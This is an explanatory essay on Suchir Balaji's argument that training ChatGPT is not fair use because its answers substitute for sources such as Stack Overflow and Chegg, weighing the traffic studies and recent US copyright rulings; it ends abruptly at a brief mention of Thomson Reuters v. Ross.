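# Suchir Balaji's market-harm argument: ChatGPT as a substitute for its data sources

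## Balaji's argument, step by step

Suchir Balaji was an American computer scientist who worked for nearly four years at OpenAI, the company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In October 2024, two months after he left, he published an essay arguing that the way OpenAI built ChatGPT is probably not covered by fair use, the rule in US copyright law that permits some copying without permission. His main reason was that ChatGPT competes with the writing and websites it was trained on.

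One of Balaji's first projects at OpenAI was WebGPT, an early model that looked things up on the web before it answered. He later organised the huge collections of online writing used to train GPT-4, one of the models behind ChatGPT (Associated Press, *Ex-OpenAI engineer and whistleblower found dead at age 26*, 2024). He was not worried about the legal side then. "With a research project, you can, generally speaking, train on any data," he told The New York Times (quoted in Meyer, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, 2024). He thought harder about the legal question after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and he left OpenAI in August 2024.

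Balaji published his essay, *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?* (2024), on his own website on 23 October 2024, the day the Times published its interview with him. He was blunter in the interview than in the essay, saying that OpenAI had violated the law and that chatbots were damaging the internet as a whole, according to eDiscovery Today's *Former OpenAI Researcher Says the Company Broke Copyright Law* (2024). He begins the essay by granting that nobody can say in general when generative AI qualifies for fair use, and concludes that none of the legal tests seems to favour ChatGPT.

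Balaji also made the argument in a shorter post on X that October, which Feminism in India's *Suchir Balaji's Death And What You Need to Know* (2024) reproduces. He writes that he knew little about copyright until the lawsuits against AI companies made him curious. He came to find fair use "a pretty implausible defense" for many of their products, because "they can create substitutes that compete with the data they're trained on". He adds that he is not a lawyer.

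Ed Newton-Rex, who had been head of audio at Stability AI, resigned in November 2023 over much the same point, as Meyer recalls. Balaji added an attempt to apply the idea to each factor in the statute, with some data. He disclosed nothing secret (Garfinkle and Schwartz, 2025, *An OpenAI whistleblower was found dead in his apartment*), so the argument has to rest on public evidence. Balaji died in November 2024, before he could develop it further. He had hoped to testify in the Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, which is now before a federal judge in Manhattan along with a dozen or so similar cases. As of November 2026, the judge had not yet ruled on fair use (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*).

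### Fair use and its four factors

US copyright law gives authors control over the copying of their work. Section 107 of the Copyright Act makes an exception for fair use, and gives criticism, news reporting, teaching and research as examples of purposes that may qualify. A company that has copied without permission can raise fair use as a defence. The judge then weighs four factors:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial.
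2. The nature of the copyrighted work. A novel gets stronger protection than a table of facts.
3. How much of the work the copier took, relative to the whole.
4. The effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

No single factor settles a case. Balaji thinks the fourth and first factors tend to count most in practice and the second least, and he starts with the fourth. He thinks the second factor is unlikely to help OpenAI much, because most online text has at least some protection. For the third, he uses information theory to estimate roughly that a non-trivial share of the information in ChatGPT's answers comes from its training data.

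AI companies draw the opposite conclusion from the same list. Their standard defence, as Meyer describes it, is that they turned the works into something else and do not compete directly with their owners. Balaji set out to refute the second claim.

### Training and retrieval

ChatGPT can draw on a web page in two ways, and his argument concerns only one of them.

In training, the developer puts a copy of the page into a very large dataset. The model repeatedly predicts which fragment of text comes next, and after each round the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions slightly. After training, the model can produce answers from those numbers without going back to the page. In retrieval, the chatbot searches the web when a user asks something, fetches a few pages and composes an answer from them, often with links.

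A chatbot's training and its web searches can both reduce visits to a website. They involve different acts of copying at different times, and a judge could find one fair and the other unfair. ChatGPT launched without web search, so its earliest answers came from training alone. Today's chatbots use both, so a lost visit can no longer be traced to one or the other.

Balaji locates the possible infringement in the copies that a developer makes for training. He concedes in his first sentence that generative models rarely produce anything substantially similar to their training data. The copying happens inside OpenAI, and the harm occurs later, when someone reads an answer. He uses the answer as evidence of what the earlier copying was for and how it affected the market, so the answer itself need not be an illegal copy.

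### The argument from market harm

The fourth-factor part of the essay comes down to four steps:

1. ChatGPT can lower the value of the works and websites that OpenAI trained it on.
2. Effects of this sort do occur. Traffic at Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell after ChatGPT's release, and shares in the homework-help company Chegg dropped after it reported that ChatGPT was hurting its growth.
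3. AI developers already pay for training data. Companies such as OpenAI and Google have signed licences with Stack Overflow, Reddit, the Associated Press and News Corp, among others.
4. Since people can sell permission to train, a developer who trains without it deprives the owner of revenue.

Balaji's argument involves two separate harms. A site can lose readers who go to ChatGPT instead, and it can lose a fee that the developer would otherwise have paid. Either can happen without the other. A publisher that keeps all its readers still goes without the fee, and a small forum that no AI company would have paid can still lose visitors. Someone could accept the first harm and reject the second, and whether lost fees count in law is a separate question. Balaji gives the fees one short paragraph. He also remarks that it is unclear why AI companies would sign licensing deals if training were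 fair use, but he doesn't develop the point. He was right not to rely on it, because a company might pay simply to avoid a lawsuit or to get the data in a more convenient form.

OpenAI rejects the first step. In a letter to the White House, quoted in Sloan's *Availability of inputs* (2025), the company said its models learn patterns from existing works and make something new "without eroding the commercial value of those existing works". So the disagreement is at least partly factual, and traffic and sales figures are the right kind of evidence for that part.

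### Why the harm must come from substitution

Balaji recognizes that the first two steps, even if true, are not enough to rule out fair use. A harsh review that quotes a book may ruin the book's sales, and the quotation can still be fair use. People who decide against the book after reading the review have learned that they don't want it; they haven't used the review as a substitute. Lost sales therefore can't be the whole test, so Balaji turns to the first fair use factor, which concerns the purpose of the use, to distinguish losses caused by substitution from losses caused by criticism.

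He traces the distinction to *Folsom v. Marsh*, an 1841 case in which the defendant had copied parts of a biography of George Washington to make his own version. The court accepted that a reviewer may quote at length for genuine criticism, but held that taking the most important parts in order "to supersede the use of the original work" was piracy. Balaji treats this distinction between replacing a work and commenting on it as the origin of fair use.

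Among modern cases, he relies most on *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023. The case concerned a magazine's use of a portrait of the musician Prince that Andy Warhol had made from a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. Lower courts had for some time framed the first factor in terms of transformative use, meaning a use with a further purpose or a different character from the original. The Supreme Court tied that idea back to substitution, which it called "copyright's bête noire". Under the ruling, if the new use is commercial and has the same or a very similar purpose to the original, the first factor will probably weigh against fair use unless the copier has some other justification. The Court also treated difference in purpose as a matter of degree.

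Between the two, he places a case that the copier won. Google scanned whole books without permission to build a search tool that displayed short snippets. A federal appeals court called this highly transformative and found that the snippets were not a significant substitute for the books. Wholesale copying by a large company for a digital product can therefore be fair use, so his argument requires ChatGPT to differ from Google's book search in what it gives readers.

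At this point Balaji makes his boldest move. Applying *Warhol* directly would mean comparing the purpose of ChatGPT with the purpose of its training data, and he admits that it is hard to say what the purpose of so broad a product is, or the purpose of the entire internet. He therefore asks something else: does the market harm from ChatGPT come from the substitutes it produces, or does it come about indirectly, as with the critic and the book? This adds two further steps to the argument:

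5. Most of the market harm arises because people use ChatGPT's answers in place of the originals.
6. ChatGPT is a commercial product, and commercial copying that yields substitutes for the originals weighs against fair use under the first factor as well as the fourth.

The exchange makes the question easier to answer with data, but it also makes both of the important factors depend on the claim that the harm is substitution. If that claim fails, Balaji loses both factors. He gives little support for a claim this important to his argument, calling it "pretty obvious" and offering one example.

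One lawyer who read the essay told Garfinkle and Schwartz that it "misunderstands the law in some fundamental ways". Another, Bradley Hulbert, thought its writer was a very smart non-lawyer who lacked a thorough grasp of the subject. Neither is quoted as saying which step is wrong, but the step from purpose to the cause of the harm is a likely candidate. OpenAI can reply that the relevant use is training a model, which has a very different purpose from any page in the dataset, however people later use the model.

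### The floating-point example

The example question is why a computer that adds 0.1 and 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, a result that puzzles many new programmers. Computers store such numbers in binary with a limited number of digits, a format called floating point. Neither 0.1 nor 0.2 has an exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. The computer stores the nearest values it can, adds them and rounds the result, which leaves a small error in the seventeenth decimal place.

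A programmer could look this up on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. Balaji prints the two answers side by side. The wording differs, and he says the answers are not substantially similar. Substantial similarity is roughly the test a court would apply if someone alleged that one answer infringed the other. But the answers serve the same basic purpose. A programmer who has read one doesn't need the other, so Stack Overflow loses a visit when the programmer asks ChatGPT instead.

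He calls this an exact substitute and then broadens the idea. Answers to three other questions would also help the puzzled programmer, "depending on how much independent thought we're willing to put in". The closest question is why 0.2 + 0.4 goes wrong in the same way, where the reader only has to swap the numbers. The next is how floating point represents decimals. An answer to that is enough for a reader who can work out that the sum of two inexact numbers may well be inexact. The last is how floating-point numbers work, and an answer to that leaves most of the reasoning to the reader. Substitution is therefore a matter of degree, and one rough measure is how much work is left for the reader.

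If that is right, a single good explanation from ChatGPT can draw visitors away from several pages at once, including pages that answer a somewhat different question. But many lawful works do this too. A second Stack Overflow answer is a substitute for the first, and a programmer who learned about floating point on Stack Overflow and went on to write a better tutorial would take readers from the site. Balaji must therefore distinguish OpenAI from the tutorial writer by the unlicensed copying that came first. The parties in the Manhattan litigation also disagree about this copying. As Hendrix sums up their positions, OpenAI and Microsoft maintain that the models "learn" from works without reproducing them, while the publishers object to unlicensed copying that yields competing products.

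The example also favors his case. The question is short and factual, and readers need nothing more once they have a correct answer. But few people who want to read a particular novel would accept another text on the same theme. Balaji believes that similar arguments apply to many generative AI products "in a wide variety of domains", but he works through no example from fiction, music or news reporting, where substitution could be much lower.

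### What Balaji left open

Balaji acknowledges the limits of his evidence. He writes that the market effects will vary a lot from source to source, and the study he cites for Stack Overflow found no similar decline at Reddit. OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data, so nobody outside the company can directly measure the effect on the market for that data. He expressly does not claim that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on Stack Overflow or Chegg, and he does not say that the losses there are a bad thing. In the essay, he keeps the legal question separate from the question of whether society is better off. But he told the Associated Press that he thought it was wrong to build a model from other people's work and then go on "competing with them in the marketplace".

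The caveat about training data weakens his argument more than he acknowledges. If OpenAI had left out every page of Stack Overflow, and ChatGPT had learned about floating point from textbooks and software manuals, it could still explain the stray 4 at the end of the sum. Stack Overflow would still lose the visit, even though OpenAI had copied none of its pages. The fourth factor concerns the effect of using a work, so a fall in a site's traffic counts against OpenAI only if copying the site's pages made ChatGPT appreciably better at replacing them.

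That is almost certainly false for one answer among millions, because removing it from the dataset would hardly change ChatGPT. It is quite plausible for the whole of Stack Overflow, and OpenAI did eventually sign a licence for the site's data. Balaji does not argue the point either way. He could not settle it with traffic figures, since the site loses the same visit whichever sources ChatGPT learned the answer from.

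## What the Stack Overflow and Chegg evidence shows

*The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024) estimates how ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 affected Stack Overflow. Balaji used its findings that traffic fell by about 12%, people posted fewer questions, and the accounts of those who still asked were older on average.

### The 12% fall in traffic

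Traffic at a website changes for many reasons, so a before-and-after comparison would prove little. Burtch and colleagues therefore estimated how many people would have visited Stack Overflow if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. They took daily traffic figures for the 1,000 most popular websites, from September 2022 to March 2023, from the web-measurement firm SimilarWeb. They then used synthetic control, a method that builds a comparison from a weighted mix of other cases.

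The researchers used software to find a mix of the other sites whose combined traffic had closely tracked Stack Overflow's up to the end of November. They then used that mix's traffic through March to estimate what Stack Overflow's would have been without ChatGPT. Stack Overflow's actual traffic was lower than the estimate by about 1 million visitors a day, or about 12% of its traffic just before ChatGPT's release. That implies the site had roughly 8.3 million visitors a day at that point (1 million divided by 0.12).

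One weakness is that the mix had only three months of autumn traffic to match. Traffic to a site that people use at work probably drops sharply at Christmas, so the estimate depends on the mix also predicting that drop correctly.

In August 2023, after charts suggesting a fall of 35% or even 50% had spread online, Stack Overflow (2023) replied that traffic that year was running about 5% below 2022. It reported a drop of about 14% in April, which it attributed to developers trying GPT-4. The company also acknowledged to Gergely, for *Are reports of StackOverflow’s fall greatly exaggerated?*, that visits from search engines were down 14% on the year and that question-and-answer activity was falling.

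The 5% is a year-over-year decline, while the 12% is measured against an estimate of what traffic would otherwise have been. Both could be right if traffic would otherwise have grown by about 7%, but it seems more likely that SimilarWeb and the company counted visitors differently. The company had better data, but it also had a reason to prefer the smaller number. By either figure, the early loss of readers was modest.

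### Fewer questions, but not on Reddit

Burtch and colleagues analyzed question volume using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected period with the change in a comparison period. They counted daily questions on Stack Overflow's 50 most popular topics from October 2022 to mid-March 2023 and over the same months a year earlier.

Suppose questions about the programming language Python fell by 5% over the first winter and by 25% over the second. The method subtracts the first change from the second and attributes the remaining 20-point drop to ChatGPT. Seasonal dips and a steady long-term decline cancel out because they affect both winters, but a decline that sped up in the second winter for some other reason would be wrongly attributed to ChatGPT. Reassuringly, the two years followed parallel trends until ChatGPT appeared, and then questions dropped markedly.

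The researchers ran the same test on Reddit forums covering most of the same topics and found no decline. They put this down to social ties, which are stronger in Reddit's developer forums than on Stack Overflow, where people mostly come for an answer and leave.

That fits Balaji's idea of substitution, since a chatbot can replace an answer more easily than it can replace a group of people. But the Reddit result fits his argument less well in another respect. OpenAI later licensed data from both Stack Overflow and Reddit, so it presumably found both useful for training, yet only Stack Overflow lost activity. The loss seems to have depended more on what people wanted from a site than on whether an AI company could learn from it.

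### A second study with a different comparison

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four other sites where ChatGPT should have made less difference. Two were the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese equivalent, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two were mathematics forums, one for university-level questions and one for research, because the free ChatGPT of the time was bad at mathematics. The researchers counted questions and answers together, week by week, from January 2022 to May 2023.

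Activity on Stack Overflow fell relative to those four sites by an average of 15% over the six months after the release, and by about 25% towards the end of that period. The researchers regard 25% as a minimum, because ChatGPT probably took some activity from the comparison sites too. Their result for questions alone is weaker, with an estimated fall of about 10% and a margin of error that includes no change.

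Weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in half a year. They had been falling by roughly 7,000 a year since 2016, so at that pace a drop of 20,000 would have taken nearly three years.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found the fall in posting that Burtch and colleagues reported, and estimated it at roughly 20% within 15 weeks. The two teams used different comparisons and found losses of a similar size, so a quirk of method is unlikely to explain the fall. The timing also supports Balaji's argument, because ChatGPT could not yet search the web in these early months.

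### Who stopped posting

The two teams disagree about which users left. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of askers' accounts began to rise soon after ChatGPT's release. Questions also became more complex, as measured by the number of words with six or more letters. The researchers concluded that newer users with simpler questions were going to ChatGPT instead.

del Rio-Chanona and colleagues sorted posts by how often the writer had posted before. Posts by first-timers fell by only about 8% relative to the comparison sites. Posts by people with between 1 and 100 earlier contributions fell by just over a fifth, and posts by those with more than 100 fell by about 15%. Votes from other users, a rough measure of quality, hardly changed. The researchers concluded that ChatGPT was not just taking beginners' questions or poor ones, and that the overall mix of experience had barely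 moved. They noted the conflict with the other study and left it open.

The findings may conflict partly because the two teams defined new users differently. Burtch and colleagues measured account age in days, and only for people asking questions, while the other team counted earlier posts and included answers. Someone who registered in 2015 but posted nothing until asking a question in 2023 is an old user by the first measure and a new user by the second.

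Later studies disagree about which contributors are withdrawing. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputation scores were withdrawing at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Du and colleagues found nearly the opposite on seven sites in Stack Exchange, the network that includes Stack Overflow. On the sites where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by close to half, while participation by committed regulars changed little, according to SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026).

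How much of the harm to Stack Overflow is substitution depends partly on who stopped posting. Beginners who ask ChatGPT instead of posting a question are using it as a substitute, but experts who stop answering usually aren't. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced users cut back more on answers than on questions, and suggest that answering brought them less recognition once fewer developers were around to see it. If so, the drop in their answers would be an indirect effect of other people's substitution.

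### Down to a thousand questions a month

Anyone can count Stack Overflow's questions through a public database, the Stack Exchange Data Explorer. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives these totals from late October 2026:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
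| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| August 2026 | 1,019 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The recent figures depend on when the database was queried. An August count published by PPC Land (2026) gave 1,076 questions for June 2026 and 1,442 for July. By late October, the database showed 1,705 for June and 1,175 for July. The database leaves out deleted questions, which could explain July's decrease but not June's increase. Monthly totals have fallen by more than 99% since ChatGPT's release, so these discrepancies don't affect the conclusion.

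Nobody has a good estimate of how much of the later fall is due to ChatGPT in particular. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues ended their comparison in May 2023 because capable models then became available in Russia and China and got better at mathematics, so the four comparison sites were no longer unaffected. OpenAI also has many rivals now. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub Copilot as the most popular coding agents among the developers surveyed.

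Question counts also leave out readers, who far outnumber the people who ever wrote for Stack Overflow. A site can lose nearly all its new questions and still keep many readers. Stack Overflow's surveys give a rough idea of how readership changed. In 2023, 42% of respondents said they visited daily. By 2025 the figure was 25%, although 82% still visited at least a few times a month (PPC Land, 2026). In the 2026 survey, 64% said they visited less for simple questions, while 16% visited more to check AI answers. Different people answer each year, and the company has recruited respondents mainly through its own channels, so they are keener users than most. Even so, readership has clearly fallen, though the surveys don't suggest a collapse as large as the one in questions.

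Stack Overflow disputes reports of its demise. In a reply of 29 October 2026, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), the company argued that people were confusing a change in how developers get knowledge with the disappearance of that knowledge. It pointed out that developers may now find an answer in an AI tool when that answer began as a post on Stack Overflow. This is a reasonable defence of the company, but it comes close to conceding Balaji's point, because the site's answers are still useful and people are getting them somewhere else.

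### The decline before ChatGPT

The best rival explanation is that Stack Overflow was already declining because of problems on the site itself. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* (2025) dates the start of the decline to 2014, when moderators began closing questions faster and in larger numbers. Its writer stopped asking questions at about that time because the site felt unwelcoming. The number of questions began to fall faster in June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Research on new users supports the complaint. In a sample of 968 of their posts, 49% had problems such as a closed question, no reply or an unexplained low score.

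The yearly totals in PPC Land's August article make 2014 look less like a turning point. The busiest month was in 2014, but the busiest year was 2016, and the total stayed above two million questions through 2017. It was still 1.86 million in 2020, helped by the pandemic, then fell 28% to 1.34 million in 2022. So there was a real decline before ChatGPT, of about 15% a year in those last two years. At that rate, programmers would have asked roughly 800,000 questions in 2025, but they asked only 108,981.

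Moderation could still have contributed to the later fall, because people who dislike a site will leave sooner once they have an alternative, and ChatGPT answers politely and doesn't close questions as duplicates. A friendlier Stack Overflow might have kept more of its users, as Reddit's developer forums did in the first months. But unfriendliness had been driving people away slowly for years, so it can't by itself explain why so many left soon after November 2022.

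*Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (2025), by researchers in Graz, Austria, gives a more hopeful account of the same period. The researchers analysed about six million posts from the two years to May 2023 and trained a model to rate each question's difficulty. They confirmed that the decline had sped up, but found that ChatGPT made the remaining questions longer and harder. They argue that people take elementary problems to the chatbot and still need other programmers for the advanced ones.

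The effects were small. Six months after the release, questions were longer by 6% of a standard deviation, a measure of how much questions normally differ in length. The direction of the change matches Burtch and colleagues' finding and supports the idea that ChatGPT replaced the easy questions first. The claim in the paper's title has held up less well. The data end when the site was still receiving tens of thousands of questions a month, and whatever protection harder questions gave it did not last.

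### Chegg

Balaji's other example, Chegg, sells homework help by subscription. The company said that customers were turning to ChatGPT instead of paying for its tools (Fortune, 2025). Balaji said its shares fell 40%, but they lost 49% in a single day in May 2023, according to Sherwood News' *ChatGPT scrambled the Chegg* (2024). Companies often blame outside forces for bad results, but this explanation is less likely to have been just an excuse because it hurt Chegg's share price.

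Chegg's share price reflects what investors expect, but its business also shrank. It lost more than half a million subscribers between ChatGPT's launch and November 2024. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.5 million, down 40% from a year earlier, as weaker site traffic reduced subscriptions (EconoTimes, *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million*, 2026). Its shares closed at $1.01 on 30 June 2026 (FinancialContent, *Chegg, Inc. Common Stock*, 2026), down from a peak of $113 in 2021.

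ChatGPT does not account for all of Chegg's decline. Demand for Chegg's services had soared during the pandemic, and Gizmodo blames both the return to classrooms and ChatGPT for reversing those gains. Chegg has since blamed Google too, suing it in February 2025 on the claim that AI-written summaries at the top of search results kept readers from reaching Chegg's site. The suit rests on antitrust law, according to the Reuters report in Slashdot's *Google's AI Previews Erode the Internet, Edtech Company Says In Lawsuit*, so a win for Chegg would not establish that training on its answers was illegal.

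Chegg also charged for its answers, which would have made them harder to collect from the open web than Stack Overflow's. ChatGPT may therefore have learned to solve the same problems from other sources. Chegg's case is good evidence that a chatbot can replace a paid product, but it gives little support to the claim that copying the product made this possible.

### Visits, training data and individual works

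The Stack Overflow evidence has a similar problem. Both academic studies estimate the effect of releasing ChatGPT, not of training it on the site. To isolate the effect of training, a researcher would need to compare ChatGPT with a version trained without the site's posts. OpenAI could in principle build such a model, but outsiders can't, and neither team attempted anything similar.

The nearest thing to evidence on this point is a pattern across topics. Burtch and colleagues found large falls in questions about self-contained coding, such as Python or the database language SQL, but much smaller ones for tools like Docker and Amazon Web Services, where the right answer often depends on a company's own set-up. The falls tended to be larger where more public code existed on GitHub, a site where programmers share their projects. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found, across 69 topics, that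 questions tended to drop more for languages used in more GitHub projects, with a moderate correlation of −0.45.

This suggests that ChatGPT was the best substitute for Stack Overflow where it had the most training data, which partly supports Balaji's argument. But the researchers counted GitHub projects, not Stack Overflow posts, so the pattern can't show whether the model learned more from GitHub or Stack Overflow. Popular languages also differ in other ways. For example, they attract more beginners with simple questions, who might have moved to a chatbot first however it was trained.

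The figures also don't measure the value of any one work, and that gap matters in copyright law. Stack Overflow holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, which millions of people wrote without charging readers. A 12% fall in visitors to the whole site is an average over all those pages. The page explaining why 0.1 and 0.2 don't add up to 0.3 may have lost most of its readers, while a page on an obscure server fault lost none.

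## Whether copyright law counts this harm

Copyright protects how a writer expresses something, but anyone may use the facts, ideas and methods. A site can therefore lose most of its readers to a rival without losing anything copyright protects. For Balaji's argument to succeed, judges must count the loss of readers to differently worded answers as harm under the fourth factor.

### Substitutes that share only the facts

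The floating-point answers are a hard case for Balaji's argument. They give the same explanation of binary arithmetic, which nobody owns, and he concedes that the texts are not substantially similar.

The federal appeals court in New York considered a very similar situation in its 2015 Google Books ruling. It imagined a student who wants to know what year Franklin Roosevelt caught polio. Google's snippet from a biography supplies the answer, 1921, and the student no longer needs the book. The court accepted that the biographer might lose a sale this way, but it generally wouldn't count such losses because the student had taken only a historical fact. Balaji quotes the court's finding that the snippets were no significant substitute for "the protected aspects of the originals", but he doesn't discuss the word "protected". Judge Sidney Stein, who is hearing the cases against OpenAI in Manhattan,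 has to follow the Google Books ruling.

Charlesworth (2025), in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*, disputes the claim that models learn only uncopyrightable information, such as facts, from the works copied for training. She argues that a model encodes the text itself in numerical form and depends on it to produce answers.

Another reply is that, under the statute, a judge considers the effect of "the use". OpenAI's use was copying whole pages for training, and the statute doesn't require a substitute to repeat the pages' wording. But Google had also copied whole books, and the court still disregarded sales lost because people could get bare facts from Google instead. Both replies are stronger for writing that people read for its style or judgement than for a short technical answer.

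Exact reproduction seems to be rare. OpenAI told the court in October 2026 that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI is a defendant, but the figure fits what Balaji believed about generative models. If it is roughly right, most of the readers that publishers lose because of ChatGPT's training are getting answers that don't copy the publishers' wording.

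### Bartz, Kadrey and market dilution

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco each ruled that training a language model on books was fair use, but they disagreed about market harm from this kind of competition (Bruni, 2026, *Training on Trial*).

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Judge William Alsup held that the training was fair use, but he did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books. The authors had argued that Claude would lead to an explosion of competing books. Alsup replied that this was no different from complaining that teaching children to write well would do the same. In his view, copyright law doesn't protect authors from that sort of competition.

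Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison with schoolchildren, because one person with a language model can produce countless books in very little time. He described a harm called market dilution, in which a flood of AI-made works reduces sales of human-written ones. An AI-written romance can substitute for a human-written one even if it copies none of its sentences. Chhabria expected authors to win many cases on this ground, and he suggested that news articles might be even more vulnerable than books. But he ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors who sued had offered no meaningful evidence of dilution.

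The US Copyright Office had reached a similar view a month earlier, in a pre-publication report on AI training. It called market dilution "uncharted territory" but reasoned that the statute covers any effect on a work's potential market. Alsup didn't follow the Office's advice, which isn't binding on courts.

Balaji's theory is narrower than dilution in that it needs only one answer that saves one programmer a visit to the source, whereas dilution needs a large volume of output. But neither harm requires the output to copy protected expression, which is what critics of dilution object to. Authors Alliance, a group that favours broad fair use, calls dilution "ordinary competition" in its brief to Stein, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* by its staff member Kang (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, gives the example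 of readers who choose AI-assisted romances over *Bridgerton*. It argues that *Bridgerton*'s author has no right to keep the new books off the market if they don't infringe.

Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, gives Balaji's argument more support, although he thinks training is highly transformative. In *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*, Sag dismisses dilution as a losing theory, but he accepts that a developer could cause a relevant harm by using extracted information to build a direct substitute for a particular source, because the source's content might then no longer be worth producing. He calls this "indirect expressive substitution". It comes close to Balaji's claim about Stack Overflow, but Balaji would have to show that ChatGPT is a direct substitute for that site, and that OpenAI made it one by copying the site's posts.

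### With and without the copying

To isolate the harm caused by copying, a judge would compare a work's value today with its value if OpenAI had released ChatGPT but trained it without that work.

Suppose Stack Overflow has 88 visitors for every 100 it would have had without ChatGPT, in line with the estimated 12% fall. Suppose also that it would have had 91 if ChatGPT had been trained without the site's posts, a figure invented for illustration. Then the site lost 3 visitors because its posts were copied, and would have lost the other 9 anyway.

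For a single work, the difference would usually be tiny. Meta argued in *Kadrey* that adding one book to the training data changed a model's scores on standard tests by less than 0.06%, which it called noise. But small individual effects don't imply a small effect overall. Suppose ten posts explain floating point, and a model can learn the explanation from any one of them. Removing any single post changes nothing, so the ten individual effects add up to zero, yet removing all ten leaves the model unable to explain it.

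The statute refers to "the copyrighted work" in the singular, which favours AI companies. However, the Supreme Court held in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994) that judges should also consider what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became unrestricted and widespread. A judge can therefore look beyond a single post and consider the effect on the whole site if every developer freely copied every similar post.

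Chhabria raised a version of this comparison in *Kadrey*. He wanted to know how the threat to the authors' sales would differ if developers were not allowed to copy the authors' books. The authors had given him nothing he could use to answer that question.

Sag agrees that training data has enormous collective value and that the typical work contributes almost nothing. He sees this as a reason to reject dilution, because copyright gives individual authors rights over particular works. *Campbell* makes it hard to dismiss collective harm altogether, but it doesn't provide a measurement of that harm. A large publisher is in a better position than a lone author because it can raise the question of harm for its whole archive at once. The publishers suing OpenAI together assert copyright in about 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York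 Times*).

### Who owns a Stack Overflow answer

Stack Overflow's users keep the copyright in their posts and release them under a Creative Commons licence. Anyone can copy and adapt the posts, even commercially, as long as they credit the writer and share any adaptation on the same terms. The company has only a non-exclusive licence to the posts, so under US law it can't sue for infringement over them.

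The company that lost the traffic has no copyright claim over the posts, and the programmers who do have one never earned money from the visits. They may have lost recognition, but it is hard to call recognition a market. Balaji doesn't address this problem, which affects his best-documented example.

The open licence doesn't settle the matter in OpenAI's favour either. ChatGPT usually doesn't credit anyone when it answers from training alone, so a writer could argue that OpenAI broke the licence's conditions. But those conditions apply only where the law requires permission, and OpenAI didn't need permission if training is fair use.

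Balaji's theory fits the Times much better than it fits Stack Overflow, because newspapers generally own their staff's articles and sell subscriptions and advertising around them. When a chatbot replaces a visit to a newspaper's site, the copyright owner is the one who loses the revenue.

### Lost licence fees

Balaji also counts the licence fees that owners lose when developers train without paying. Critics call this circular, because an owner is entitled to a fee only if the developer needed permission, which is what the judge has to decide. If lost fees counted as harm, almost any fair use would cause harm, since a novelist could always offer to sell reviewers the right to quote. Judges Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees, and Chhabria gave circularity as his reason.

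In a 1994 case about Texaco scientists who photocopied journal articles, the New York appeals court counted lost fees only in markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Publishers were already selling permission to photocopy through a clearing house, so the court counted their lost fees. But it later held that copyright owners can't claim fees for a transformative use simply by offering to sell permission for it.

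The two rulings largely remove the circularity, but they make the fourth factor, market harm, depend on the first, the purpose of the use. Lost licensing fees probably don't count if training is highly transformative, however many licensing deals exist, and probably do count if it isn't. Balaji presents the lost fee as a separate harm, but he can't rely on it if he loses on the first factor.

The two sides also disagree about what the licensing deals show. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, told Stein that robust licensing markets for AI training exist, citing the Times's deal with Amazon and Getty Images' deal with the AI search company Perplexity. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, replies that licences bought for access or to avoid a lawsuit don't establish a broader market.

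Balaji's list of data sellers gives Sag some support. Two of the four, Reddit and Stack Overflow, don't own the copyright in most of what they sold, because their users keep it. Their customers were paying at least partly for a reliable supply of data. The Associated Press and News Corp are better examples for Balaji, because they own much of their material.

Sag considers clearing rights across the whole internet impossible because of its scale. A developer with $1 billion to spend on 10 billion web pages could offer ten cents a page, and finding most of the owners would cost far more than that. In its 2025 report, the Copyright Office said it would count lost fees where licensing is available or feasible, but accepted that the fourth factor may favour the developer where licensing can't work. Under that approach, the Times could have a claim to lost fees while the owner of a small programming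 blog had none.

### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

On 29 September 2026, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia ruled against Ross in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the first US appellate decision on whether AI training can be fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*.

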